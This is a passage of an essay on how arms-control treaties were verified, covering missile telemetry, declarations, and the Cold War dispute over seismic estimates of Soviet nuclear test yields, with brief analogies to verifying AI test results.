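Over the life of New START, the two sides carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons.

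### Missile telemetry

In these declarations, states reported how many weapons they had. The closest precedent for trusting a rival's test results is missile telemetry. During a test flight, instruments on the missile measure its acceleration, fuel pressure, temperature and other conditions. The missile transmits the readings by radio because it will be destroyed by the end of the flight. Engineers need these readings to learn whether the missile worked, and a rival with a good antenna can record them too.

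An analyst can work out a good deal from acceleration alone. If an engine pushes with constant force, a lighter vehicle accelerates faster. Suppose the last section of a missile accelerates at *a*₁ before it releases a warhead and *a*₂ afterwards. The warhead's share of the mass is then

1 − *a*₁/*a*₂

If acceleration rises by 10% when the missile releases a warhead, that warhead made up about 9% of the mass before release. Repeating the calculation at each release gives the number and relative weight of the warheads.

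In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to encrypt some of its telemetry, and in 1979 the United States lost two listening posts in northern Iran after the Iranian revolution. As a compromise, the SALT II negotiators agreed that each side could transmit telemetry however it liked, even encrypted, unless this impeded verification of the treaty. But they did not specify which readings verification required. Soviet officials invited the Americans to name the ones they needed, and the Americans refused because the answer would have revealed what their antennas could pick up.

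SALT II allowed each side one new type of light long-range missile. The Soviet Union declared the SS-24 as its new type and described another missile, the SS-25, as a modernised SS-13. The truth of that description depended partly on whether the payload capacities of the SS-25 and SS-13 differed by more than 5%. Telemetry could have helped to show this, but the Soviet Union had encrypted much of it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Reagan cited the SS-25, excess Soviet launchers and the encryption when he abandoned the SALT II limits in May 1986. He said that future decisions about American forces would be based on the threat from Soviet forces and no longer on SALT standards, according to a summary by the Aerospace Corporation (2021).

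The START I treaty replaced the compromise with a rule that left little to interpretation. Each side had to broadcast all the measurements taken on board during a test flight. With limited exceptions, neither could encrypt or jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam that the other side could not intercept, or store the data in a capsule for later recovery. After the flight, the side that ran the test also had to hand over tapes of the broadcast and the information needed to interpret them.

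The tapes filled gaps in the monitor's own recordings. Altering a tape was risky because the host could not be sure that the monitor had missed the original reading. The host also could not easily hide a failed test, because American and Soviet early-warning satellites detected missile launches and a separate 1988 agreement required advance notice of them. The monitor could therefore check whether it had received a tape for every flight.

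Even a complete telemetry tape shows only what a missile did on one flight. The country running the test decides what to load, and a missile that releases three warheads in a test may be able to carry ten. A full transcript of an AI test has the same limit, because the result depends on how well the testers draw out the model's abilities.

New START reduced the exchange of telemetry to at most five launches a year on each side, and each side chose which of its own to share. American officials accepted this because the new treaty did not limit payload weight and inspectors could count warheads directly, so they no longer needed telemetry to verify it. The change made the exchange a weaker precedent for sharing AI test results, because a side that chooses which five flights to share can leave out the most revealing ones, although its rival still knows that the other flights took place. *Trust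 but Quantify* scores New START's verification provisions at 56.8 out of 100, only about two points below START I's, so its index barely reflects the change.

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 and stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own data, including telemetry. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

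### Disputed tanks and unchecked laboratories

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in November 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of these weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. The move did not violate the treaty, but it made Western governments suspicious of the Soviet data, which also listed far fewer inspection sites than they had expected.

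Moscow had also assigned three army divisions to coastal defence and argued that the treaty did not cover their tanks because they now belonged to the navy. Everyone knew where the divisions were and disagreed only about whether they counted, so satellites could not settle the dispute. The other signatories rejected the Soviet reading, and the United States held up ratification. In June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to offset the disputed weapons with cuts elsewhere and promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of the weapons it had moved east. Western governments had enough information to catch the omission and could withhold ratification until Moscow corrected it.

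Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been asked to file annual declarations on their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and later also on past weapons programmes. Many members file nothing in a given year, and nobody has the authority to check the declarations that the others file. Tefera and colleagues compare this kind of reporting to marking one's own homework.

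The Soviet Union filed declarations while running the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The West learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but American and British officials considered Russia's declaration that year incomplete as well.

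### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors distinguish a declaration's *correctness* (everything in it is true) from its *completeness* (it leaves nothing out). They can test correctness directly by visiting declared sites, and under the INF and START treaties they found mostly small errors.

Completeness has been the weaker point. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds no known major failures in the strongest systems, including those of INF, START I and New START, though this depends on not counting the 72 undeclared SS-23s as one. He does find failures in the International Atomic Energy Agency's early system for checking that states without nuclear weapons were not building them. It concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb in the years before the 1991 Gulf War while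 inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. The agency later gained wider access and began to use tips from national intelligence services.

Omissions were easiest to catch when the missing item left a trace that the monitor could detect on its own. A silo takes months to dig and a missile launch is visible from space, but the SS-23s in Eastern Europe and the laboratories of Biopreparat were housed in what looked like ordinary military and civilian sites. Even where detection was doubtful, Nitze could argue that hidden missiles would lose their value without tests and trained crews. A suppressed AI test result needs neither, and satellites cannot detect its deletion. If the model is open-weight, a rival can run its own tests and may find what the developer left out. If the model is closed, the rival would need some other record of how many tests took place, like the one that launch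 notices and early-warning satellites provided for missiles.

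## The dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests

A large nuclear test is much harder to hide than a bad AI test result. Seismometers worldwide record an underground explosion of 150 kilotons, and seismologists can easily tell it from an earthquake. From 1976, when the two superpowers began to observe the unratified Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States therefore knew about every Soviet test near the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, but was much less sure of their size. American analysts overestimated how large the tests were, and between 1981 and 1990 the government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations that better measurements later did not confirm.

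### From ground motion to kilotons

To estimate the yield of a distant explosion, analysts calculate its seismic magnitude from the ground motion at many stations, then convert the magnitude into kilotons with a curve fitted to explosions of known yield.

American analysts relied mainly on P waves, which travel through the body of the earth much as sound travels through air and arrive first. At each station,

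magnitude = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + *B*

*A* is the height of the largest wave in the first few seconds, in nanometres. *T* is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and *B* corrects for the distance from the explosion. Suppose the largest wave is 250 nanometres high, its cycle lasts one second, and *B* is 3.8. The magnitude is then 2.4 + 3.8, or 6.2. If absorption by the rock along the way had halved the wave's height, the magnitude would have been 5.9. Results from individual stations differ by a few tenths of a unit because local rock can focus or amplify the waves, so analysts average the results from many stations.

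For the second step, the United States knew the yields of its own tests in Nevada and of some French tests in the Sahara. The government kept the details of its curve secret. The seismologist Lynn Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, published one for the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan:

magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

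On this curve, a small error in magnitude causes a large error in the estimated yield. An analyst who reads the magnitude 0.1 too high will overestimate the yield by about a third.

### Hot rock under Nevada

The Nevada test site lies in a geologically young region where the rock deep underground is unusually hot and may be partly molten. This rock absorbs much of the energy of P waves, while the old, cold, solid rock beneath the Kazakhstan site lets them through with little loss. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore produces larger waves at distant stations than an identical one in Nevada, and an analyst who uses a Nevada curve for both will overestimate the size of the Soviet explosion. The French tests did not reveal this problem because the rock beneath the Sahara site also weakens the waves.

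An American test showed that the Nevada formula could overestimate yields at other sites. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device, Longshot, on an Alaskan island where the rock transmits seismic waves well. Analysts who applied the formula to P waves recorded far away got 300 kilotons, nearly four times the true yield.

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, puts the difference between the two main test sites at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units and uses 0.35 in its calculations. Sykes also uses 0.35 for explosions in similar rock.

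A Soviet test exactly at the treaty limit shows what this does to a yield estimate. The logarithm of 150 is 2.18, so the magnitude is 4.48 + 0.79 × 2.18, or about 6.2. A parallel curve for Nevada, 0.35 units lower, starts from 4.13 instead of 4.48. On that curve,

log₁₀(yield) = (6.2 − 4.13) / 0.79 = 2.62

and the yield appears to be about 415 kilotons. If the analyst applies half the necessary correction, the result is about 250 kilotons. Without any correction, a difference of 0.3 would give 360 kilotons and one of 0.4 would give 480.

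The error could be even larger. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) uses a Nevada curve on which a magnitude of 6.2 corresponds to 600 to 700 kilotons. Sykes notes that most American tests were in softer rock than the Soviet ones, which raises the overall difference to 0.4 or 0.5 magnitude units. With a difference of 0.5, the calculation above gives about 640 kilotons.

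Several kinds of evidence pointed to a bias. Geologists had measured high heat flow in the western United States, and both P waves and the slower S waves behaved there as they do in hot rock. Surface waves allowed a more direct check because they travel along the earth's outer layers and largely avoid the hot zone. An explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan that produced equal surface waves should therefore have about the same yield. When seismologists compared such pairs, the Soviet explosions had larger P waves.

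Some of the evidence came from Soviet seismologists, who had for decades published the arrival times of P waves at their standard stations, including one at Semipalatinsk, near the Kazakhstan test site. Hot rock delays P waves as well as weakening them, so Evernden could use the arrival times to estimate a bias of 0.45. Soviet scientists had little reason to falsify these routine earthquake records to influence a later dispute about bombs.

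### The correction of 1977

Studies within the Defense Department had shown the bias by the early 1970s, and the department cleared them for publication, but the government did not accept their conclusions. When the treaty's 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began to report Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately to Moscow, which rejected the charge.

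In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel unanimously accepted that the estimates needed correcting. But it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, as Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine recount in *The politics of verification*. Evernden and Marsh put the official figure at 0.2, when the evidence at the time pointed to at least 0.40.

The table shows the yields that analysts would read for a true 150-kiloton test, using the slope of Sykes's curve.

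| Correction applied | If the true bias is 0.35 | If the true bias is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 415 kilotons | 555 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 230 kilotons | 310 kilotons |
| The full bias | 150 kilotons | 150 kilotons |

The panel chose a low figure so that it could be fairly sure it wasn't underestimating the size of Soviet tests. This reduced the chance of missing an illegal test but raised the chance of mistaking a legal test for a violation. Officials then treated the inflated estimates as evidence of cheating. The panel's caution would have done little harm if they had required an estimate far above 150 kilotons before alleging a violation.

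Critics of the treaty thought the panel had corrected too much. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) describes the change as an order from the Carter White House that roughly halved the estimates and spared the administration a confrontation with Moscow. "Roughly halved" is accurate, since a correction of 0.2 lowers each estimate by 44%. But the seismic evidence supported a larger reduction, so suspecting a political motive was no reason to reject the correction.

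Heritage's better argument did not depend on the size of the bias. Waves from two explosions at the same site pass through the same rock, so an analyst can compare the explosions without knowing how much the rock weakens the waves. The largest Soviet tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those of 1976 to 1978. If the earlier tests had been at the 150-kiloton limit, the later ones must have been near 300 kilotons. For the later tests to be legal, the Soviet Union must have spent more than two years testing at no more than half the permitted yield, which Heritage found hard to believe.

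Soviet testing before the treaty makes this less surprising. By Sykes's estimates, the Soviet Union carried out three tests of between 140 and 200 kilotons at the Shagan River part of the Kazakhstan site in 1972 and 1973, and then none above 120 until June 1979. The lull began almost a year before the two leaders signed the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment also mentions that Soviet officials may have moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic site. Together, these points undermine the assumption that the tests of 1976 to 1978 must have been at the limit, though neither proves compliance.

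Heritage also calculated that the Soviet Union could be in compliance only if the uncertainty in American estimates approached a factor of four, which it considered implausible. Yet Evernden and Marsh found that the uncorrected Nevada curve gave yields three to four times as large as surface waves did. An error of about that size did exist, but it was a bias in the curve that could be corrected.

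The treaty provided a way to measure the bias. After ratification, each side would tell the other the yields of two past explosions in each distinct testing area. Heritage objected that Moscow could lie. If Soviet officials reported a 300-kiloton explosion as 150, American analysts would adjust their curve to fit, and every later 300-kiloton test would look legal. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that the data would be of doubtful value unless the United States could verify the yields. Senators who withheld their consent to ratification because of the uncertainty also delayed data that might have reduced it.

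### What a "factor of two" means

Seismologists describe the uncertainty of a yield estimate as a factor. A factor of two means the true yield has a 95% chance of being between half and twice the estimate. If analysts estimated the yields of many 150-kiloton tests with this uncertainty, 95% of their estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and about half between 118 and 190.

In early 1987 Robert Barker, a senior Pentagon official, told two Senate committees that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have an actual yield as high as 300. The 95 percent applies to the whole range from 75 to 300 kilotons, and a true yield near the top of it is unlikely. A senator could easily have missed this and concluded that the Soviet Union was almost certain to get away with tests of twice the legal size. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a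 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 kilotons or less. The office puts the odds that every test in a series would appear that small at about one in 1,600 for two 300-kiloton tests and one in 64,000 for three.

The odds for two and three tests understate the risk. Multiplying the chances is valid only if the errors are independent, but the Office itself attributes most of the uncertainty about Soviet tests to the bias, which affects all of them alike. If American analysts had corrected for it too much, they would have underestimated the size of every test in a series. To exploit this, Soviet officials would have had to know about the mistake. In fact, the Americans corrected too little and overestimated the size of the tests.

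Random measurement error can also make a country that obeys the limit appear to break it. If the Soviet Union had carried out 20 tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, and the estimates had a factor-of-two uncertainty, there would have been a 92% chance of at least one test appearing to be 225 kilotons or more. The Office therefore recommends looking at the whole pattern of tests. Depending on the method, about 10 of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the limit. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit.

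Combining different kinds of waves reduces the scatter. If *n* methods each have an uncertainty factor *K*, and their errors are independent, the combined factor is

*K*^(1/√*n*)

If each method is uncertain by a factor of two, combining two methods reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Besides P waves, seismologists could use surface waves and *Lg* waves, which travel through the earth's crust. At the Nevada site, the three kinds of measurement had uncertainty factors of 1.45, 2.13 and 1.74, and a weighted average reduced the uncertainty to 1.33. But averaging does not remove an error that all the methods share, just as repeating an AI evaluation does not remove a bias in the evaluator's method.

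For Soviet tests near the limit, the Office of Technology Assessment expected the combined methods to have an uncertainty factor of 1.5 or 1.6, or 1.3 if the two sides first calibrated the Soviet site with explosions of known yield. The government continued to quote a factor of two. In 1974 it had accepted a factor of two at 90% confidence, equivalent to about 2.5 at the 95% level used later. By the late 1980s it was asking for 1.3, the same accuracy it claimed for an on-site method that it wanted Moscow to accept. This supports Gallagher's view that governments decide how much verification is enough partly on political grounds.

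### How large the largest tests were

Those who alleged cheating estimated the largest Soviet tests at 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the University of Alaska's Geophysical Institute. A 150-kiloton test would produce estimates across much of that range if analysts used a Nevada curve with too little correction or none.

Sykes and Ines Cifuentes reached a very different result in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984). They found that the seven largest Soviet explosions between 1976 and 1982 were nearly identical in size and close to 150 kilotons. An underground explosion can release stress already present in the surrounding rock, as a small earthquake would, and this distorts the surface waves. Sykes and Cifuentes therefore selected Soviet tests that had released little stress, calculated their yields from surface waves, and used those yields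 to set the P-wave curve for Kazakhstan, from which they estimated the yields of the other tests there.

A government testing right up to a limit would be expected to produce such a cluster. But the cluster alone does not show where the limit was, since seven tests of 300 kilotons would also have produced nearly identical waves. The estimate of the tests' absolute size depended on the surface waves. The corrected P waves agreed with that estimate, but they were not fully independent evidence because the surface waves had been used to set their scale.

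Later work left room for a small excess:

- Evernden and Marsh estimated an average of about 175 kilotons for the largest tests, even with a bias of 0.45. They expected the explanation to be some detail of the geology or a slight error in the curve, and they saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150.
- The Office of Technology Assessment reported estimates for the six largest tests from 1976 to 1986. The P waves gave between 140 and 176 kilotons, and the average was about 150 when surface waves were included where available.
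- Sykes in 1991 found five tests since 1976 with estimates between 157 and 170 kilotons. He considered them consistent with compliance but could not exclude an excess of 10% or less. His curve barely changed when he left out yields that Soviet scientists had since published.

Evernden and Marsh also looked for evidence outside seismology. American intelligence agencies believed, on other grounds, that several new Soviet missiles carried warheads of 300 to 600 kilotons. With the official correction of 0.2, five large tests at Novaya Zemlya before 1976 appeared to be 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead. A correction of 0.35 reduced them to 400 to 500 kilotons, within the range of the warheads. This argument holds only if the Soviet Union tested its warheads at full yield, so it is weaker than the comparison of waves, but it supports the same conclusion. The bias affected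 estimates of the total yield of Soviet testing as well as judgments about treaty compliance. Without a correction, all Soviet underground tests combined came to 59 megatons (millions of tonnes of TNT), compared with 19 when Evernden and Marsh applied their preferred values.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, also found no evidence of cheating, and its director repeated that conclusion to Congress in 1985. Since the laboratory's work depended on testing, it had little reason to make the Soviet record look better than it was.

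### Obstruction or prudence

The accusations continued anyway. In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, testified that the evidence for a "likely violation" had become stronger. A congressional committee asked for his reasoning, and his reply treated the lack of proof of compliance as evidence of a violation. He said the US government considered violations likely because it could not yet verify beyond reasonable doubt that Moscow was complying.

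Several of the Reagan administration's actions fit Van der Vink and Paine's charge that opponents of a complete test ban exploited the uncertainty to delay one. The administration turned down a congressional proposal for 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union while complaining about the lack of data from there. Its witnesses called the Office of Technology Assessment's study flawed, but when the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked them for technical evidence, they gave none. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials welcomed the on-site method because it was useless for policing a complete ban and time spent on it would help delay one.

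Neither writer was neutral. Van der Vink had directed the study that the administration attacked, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured a test ban. Gaffney's statement is valuable because he opposed a ban. But a wish to block a ban cannot explain how the mistake began, because the Carter administration wanted a complete ban when the Air Force's panel chose the low correction and diplomats protested about Soviet tests. Excessive caution seems to have caused the early overestimates, and opponents of a ban later had a motive to leave them uncorrected.

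In September 1990, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* was more sympathetic to the government's doubts. By then, American experts knew more about Soviet geology and had lowered their estimates of the size of past tests. The Committee ruled out any major violation of the 150-kiloton limit. It found the record consistent with either full compliance or a few slight violations, for which it saw no clear military reason. The government could not tell which had occurred, and the Committee thought this was sufficient reason to negotiate stricter checks.

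Slight violations are hard to rule out even with good measurements. If a correctly calibrated method has an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a test at exactly 150 kilotons will produce a reading above the limit half the time, and one at 165 kilotons will do so about three-quarters of the time. By Bayes' rule, an analyst who initially saw a 30% chance that a test was 10% over the limit would raise that estimate only to about 39% after a reading above 150.

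The treaty's negotiators knew that weapon designers cannot predict yields exactly, so the two sides had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The uncertainty that remained in 1990 was therefore partly about breaches that the agreement would have excused.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had a sound case for better measurements, because nobody could be sure from a distance that the correction was exactly right. That case held whether or not the Soviet Union had cheated, and the evidence never justified calling violations likely. The Bush administration had already stopped using the word "likely" in February 1990, writing instead that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate consented to ratification on 25 September, eleven days after the Committee submitted its findings.

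## Joint experiments and the exchange of nuclear test data

By the time the Senate voted on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in September 1990, the argument over seismic bias had lost much of its force. Two years earlier, Soviet scientists had used their own equipment to measure an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, from a hole about ten metres from the bomb. A month later, American scientists did the same for a Soviet explosion.

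### The data promised in 1974

The treaty's negotiators had expected to deal with the bias much sooner, and without visits. The *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America*, signed with the treaty in 1974, required each side to describe the rock at its test sites, including its density, its porosity and the speed of seismic waves through it. For each geologically distinct area, each side also had to give the date, time, depth, location and yield of two explosions. The yields had to be as near as possible to 150 kilotons and no lower than 15.

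An analyst with these figures can draw a curve for Soviet rock instead of using one from Nevada. The second explosion is also a partial check on the first. Suppose the host declares yields of 60 and 120 kilotons. On a curve with the same slope as Sykes's, the larger explosion's magnitude should be 0.79 × log₁₀(2), or 0.24, higher than the smaller one's. If the monitor's seismometers show a difference of only 0.1, at least one declared yield is probably false. But this check would not detect the lie that Heritage feared if the host halved both declared yields, because their ratio would stay the same.

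The Ford administration's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* explained in 1976 that each side would judge the other's tests mainly with its own seismometers, and that the calibration explosions could be old or new. The two sides were to exchange the data when they ratified the treaty, and could look at it beforehand. Since neither ratified, they exchanged no yields until June 1988, twelve years after the 150-kiloton limit took effect.

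### Private seismometers near the Soviet site

The US government had an earlier chance to put a seismic station in the Soviet Union. In 1979, during talks on a complete test ban, American negotiators proposed one at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviet side agreed a few months later. *The politics of verification* recounts that by then Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, Washington had tightened its controls on technology exports, and it decided that it could not supply the equipment.

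A private group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up monitoring around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan before the US government did. It reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986 and installed three temporary seismic stations. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987, so the stations had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record at first. The university seismologists recruited by the council used conventional explosives instead. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, the seismologists said their results showed that they could detect nuclear explosions from hundreds of miles away, tell them from earthquakes and industrial blasts, and estimate their yields.

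Scientists know the exact size of a conventional charge, so they can learn from it how well the local rock transmits waves. But such charges are tiny compared with the 150-kiloton limit, and the stations alone could not settle whether Moscow had broken it. They did show that the Soviet authorities would accept foreign instruments close to one of their most secret sites. In return, the arrangement put stations in California and Nevada, and the Soviet Union later used data from them to measure an American test. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey began a larger exchange of seismic stations with the Soviet Academy.

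### A cable that the explosion crushes

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. It measures how fast the shock wave from a bomb spreads through the surrounding rock in the first few thousandths of a second:

1. Drillers bore a second hole, known as a satellite hole, beside the one that will contain the bomb. For a 150-kiloton test, both are about 650 metres deep and the gap between them is about ten metres.
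2. Technicians lower an electrical cable into the satellite hole and fill the hole around it.
3. A recorder on the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable, as often as every ten millionths of a second, and times their reflections from the far end.
4. The shock wave crushes the cable, starting near the bomb and working upwards, so the reflections come back sooner and sooner.
5. From the shrinking length of the cable, an analyst calculates the radius of the shock wave at each moment, and from that the yield.

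Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, gives the formula that American analysts used for the last step. With its exponents combined, it is

*R* = 6.29 × *W*^0.175 × *t*^0.475

*R* is the radius of the shock wave in metres, *W* the yield in kilotons and *t* the time since the explosion in milliseconds. Because the yield has such a small exponent, doubling it increases the radius by only 13%. Turning the formula round to find the yield therefore magnifies any error in the radius:

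*W* = [*R* / (6.29 × *t*^0.475)]^5.71

A shock wave that reaches 18.3 metres after 1.5 milliseconds indicates a yield of about 150 kilotons. If a one-metre error in the cable's position leads the analyst to calculate 19.3 metres instead, the estimate rises to about 200 kilotons. The electronics can locate the crushed end of the cable to within about five centimetres, so the greater risk of error comes from a poor survey of the two holes or a cable that does not run straight in its hole.

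The formula is also less general than it looks. American scientists fitted it to their own tests, mostly in Nevada, where the shock wave was briefly about the same size in several kinds of rock. Lamb writes that the reason is not well understood and that other rocks behave differently. Even in Nevada, the formula gave only about 60% of the true yield for one small test in loose sediment.

The estimated yield also depends on which part of the record analysts use. In an American test of 62 kilotons in granite, measurements over 4.5 milliseconds gave yields from 45 to 175 kilotons, with an average of 110. Analysts who knew from earlier tests which part of the record to use got an average of 60. They have less to guide that choice when the rock is unfamiliar. The position of the bomb inside its container can also mislead them. Van der Vink and Paine cite calculations in which placing it at one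 end changed the apparent yield by a factor of three or four.

In August 1986 the administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites, for explosions above 50 kilotons in rock like that of earlier American tests. It based this prediction on four trials with the cable in a satellite hole. Even if all four readings fell within the claimed range, they would be weak evidence, because a method that stayed within the range only 80% of the time would have a 41% chance of producing four such readings in a row. Americans also had data from several dozen satellite holes with an older cable system, but Lamb knew of no comprehensive review of the method's accuracy.

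CORRTEX and seismology both infer the yield from the motion of the ground, and both depend on knowing the properties of the rock, although officials told Congress that only CORRTEX was a "direct" measurement. The advantage of CORRTEX was that the shock wave travels only a few metres before it reaches the cable, so the measurement avoided the hot rock deep under Nevada. It could therefore be used once to measure the bias in seismic estimates, and seismologists could then correct for that bias at the same site. CORRTEX could not detect secret tests, because someone has to drill the hole and install the cable beforehand.

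### One explosion at each site

In April 1987 the Soviet Union suggested experiments at both countries' test sites to compare the two methods. President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to the Joint Verification Experiment that December, and 20 specialists from each side inspected the other's site in January. The rules, signed at the Moscow summit at the end of May 1988, ran to 105 pages. *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that the governments wanted the comparison so they could agree on verification rules and ratify the treaty. They also wanted to know whether foreign scientists could work beside a bomb without learning its design.

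The host would explode one bomb of 100 to 150 kilotons at its own site. Both sides would put cables in the bomb's hole and in a satellite hole, and estimate the yield from distant seismometers. On 28 June they exchanged the yields, locations and geology of five large tests each had carried out since 1978, along with recordings from five of their seismic stations. They also exchanged rock samples from their sites. Troy Wade, the acting head of American nuclear weapons production, told the Los Angeles Times that his side had never seen Soviet yields before.

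The five yields were more useful than the two promised in 1974 because the experiment let American scientists check them. They measured one explosion in Kazakhstan themselves and could then compare its seismic waves with those of the earlier tests. If the measured explosion was 115 kilotons and an earlier one nearby had a magnitude 0.1 higher, the earlier one must have been about 154 kilotons. The scientists would have noticed a Soviet declaration of 75 kilotons, even if Moscow had halved all five yields to keep their ratios right.

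The experiment's design had a weakness. To test an instrument properly, scientists compare its readings with a value they know by other means. The Soviet Union had proposed that each side supply the bomb for the explosion on the other's territory, so that the visitors would know roughly what yield to expect. Instead, each host used its own bomb. The two sides agreed to treat the cable reading from the bomb's hole as the true yield for the experiment, which left only the seismic estimates and the host's word about the planned yield to check that reading against.

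Both countries guarded their secrets. In Nevada, where 45 Soviet visitors were working by August, an orange plastic fence kept uninvited Americans out of the Soviet trailers. Another fence protected the cables between the bomb and the Soviet instruments, with signs warning that guards could use deadly force. In July Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock from the Soviet test site in crates that three Americans had packed to take home. American officials called it a misunderstanding, and the State Department said the three would not go back.

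### The readings

The United States exploded its bomb on 17 August and the Soviet Union followed on 14 September. Neither government published its full results, but officials and newspapers disclosed several figures.

| | Nevada | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Planned or agreed yield | about 140 kilotons | 100–150 kilotons |
| American cables | about 155 and 163 kilotons | 115 kilotons |
| Soviet cables | – | 122 kilotons |
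| Seismic estimate | 140 kilotons (Soviet) | 113 kilotons (Sykes and Ekstrom) |

In Nevada, the American CORRTEX method put the yield of an American test above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that CORRTEX had registered an American "violation", while the Soviet seismic method, which American specialists dismissed as unreliable, had given the planned yield of 140 kilotons. American seismometers reportedly gave about the same figure. The State Department insisted that the test conformed to the limit, and it probably did. But in June, William Burns had treated the lack of proof of compliance as grounds for suspicion. If Moscow had reasoned the same way, it would have called the test a likely violation.

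The readings do not show that CORRTEX had failed. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, both readings were within a factor of 1.3 of it, and a method with that uncertainty would read above 150 kilotons about 30% of the time. The readings fit less well with the State Department's claim that the method was accurate to 15% in Nevada. If that claim was true, Lamb puts the chance of a single reading above 160 kilotons at about one in 40, and the chance of the two readings together at about one in 300. The second figure assumes that the errors were independent, which is doubtful because both cables recorded the same shock wave in the same rock. The true yield may also have been higher than planned. The Energy Department reportedly decided to check it by analysing the radioactive debris, a method that the two governments had avoided for monitoring because it can reveal a bomb's design.

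The Americans learned more about the old dispute from the Kazakhstan result. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment*, combined body waves and surface waves to get 113 kilotons, 2% below the American cable reading and 7% below the Soviet one. They used curves that seismologists had drawn before the explosion, so the curves had not been adjusted to fit the answer. The close match was partly luck. Surface waves alone allowed a yield of up to 145 kilotons, and one explosion cannot show how often a method will come within 2%.

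Still, a much larger error would have been obvious. On Sykes's curve, a 115-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst using the Nevada curve without a correction would have estimated its yield at about 320 kilotons. The correction of 0.2 that the Air Force's panel chose in 1977 would have reduced the estimate to about 180 kilotons, still over the limit, while the yield measured with the cables was well under it.

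A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use. The statement is dated 14 September, the day of the second explosion, so it almost certainly came before any careful analysis of the results. Those results supported seismology at least as well as they supported CORRTEX.

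Some participants valued the personal contact more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, later said that the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist, recalled an American colleague in Kazakhstan who could no longer imagine how their countries could start a war with each other. These men enjoyed the work, which may color their memories, but the two countries' weapons laboratories went on to cooperate for more than 20 years. Goodwill between the governments was less durable, and in 2018 neither marked the experiment's thirtieth anniversary.

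### Secret yields and published ones

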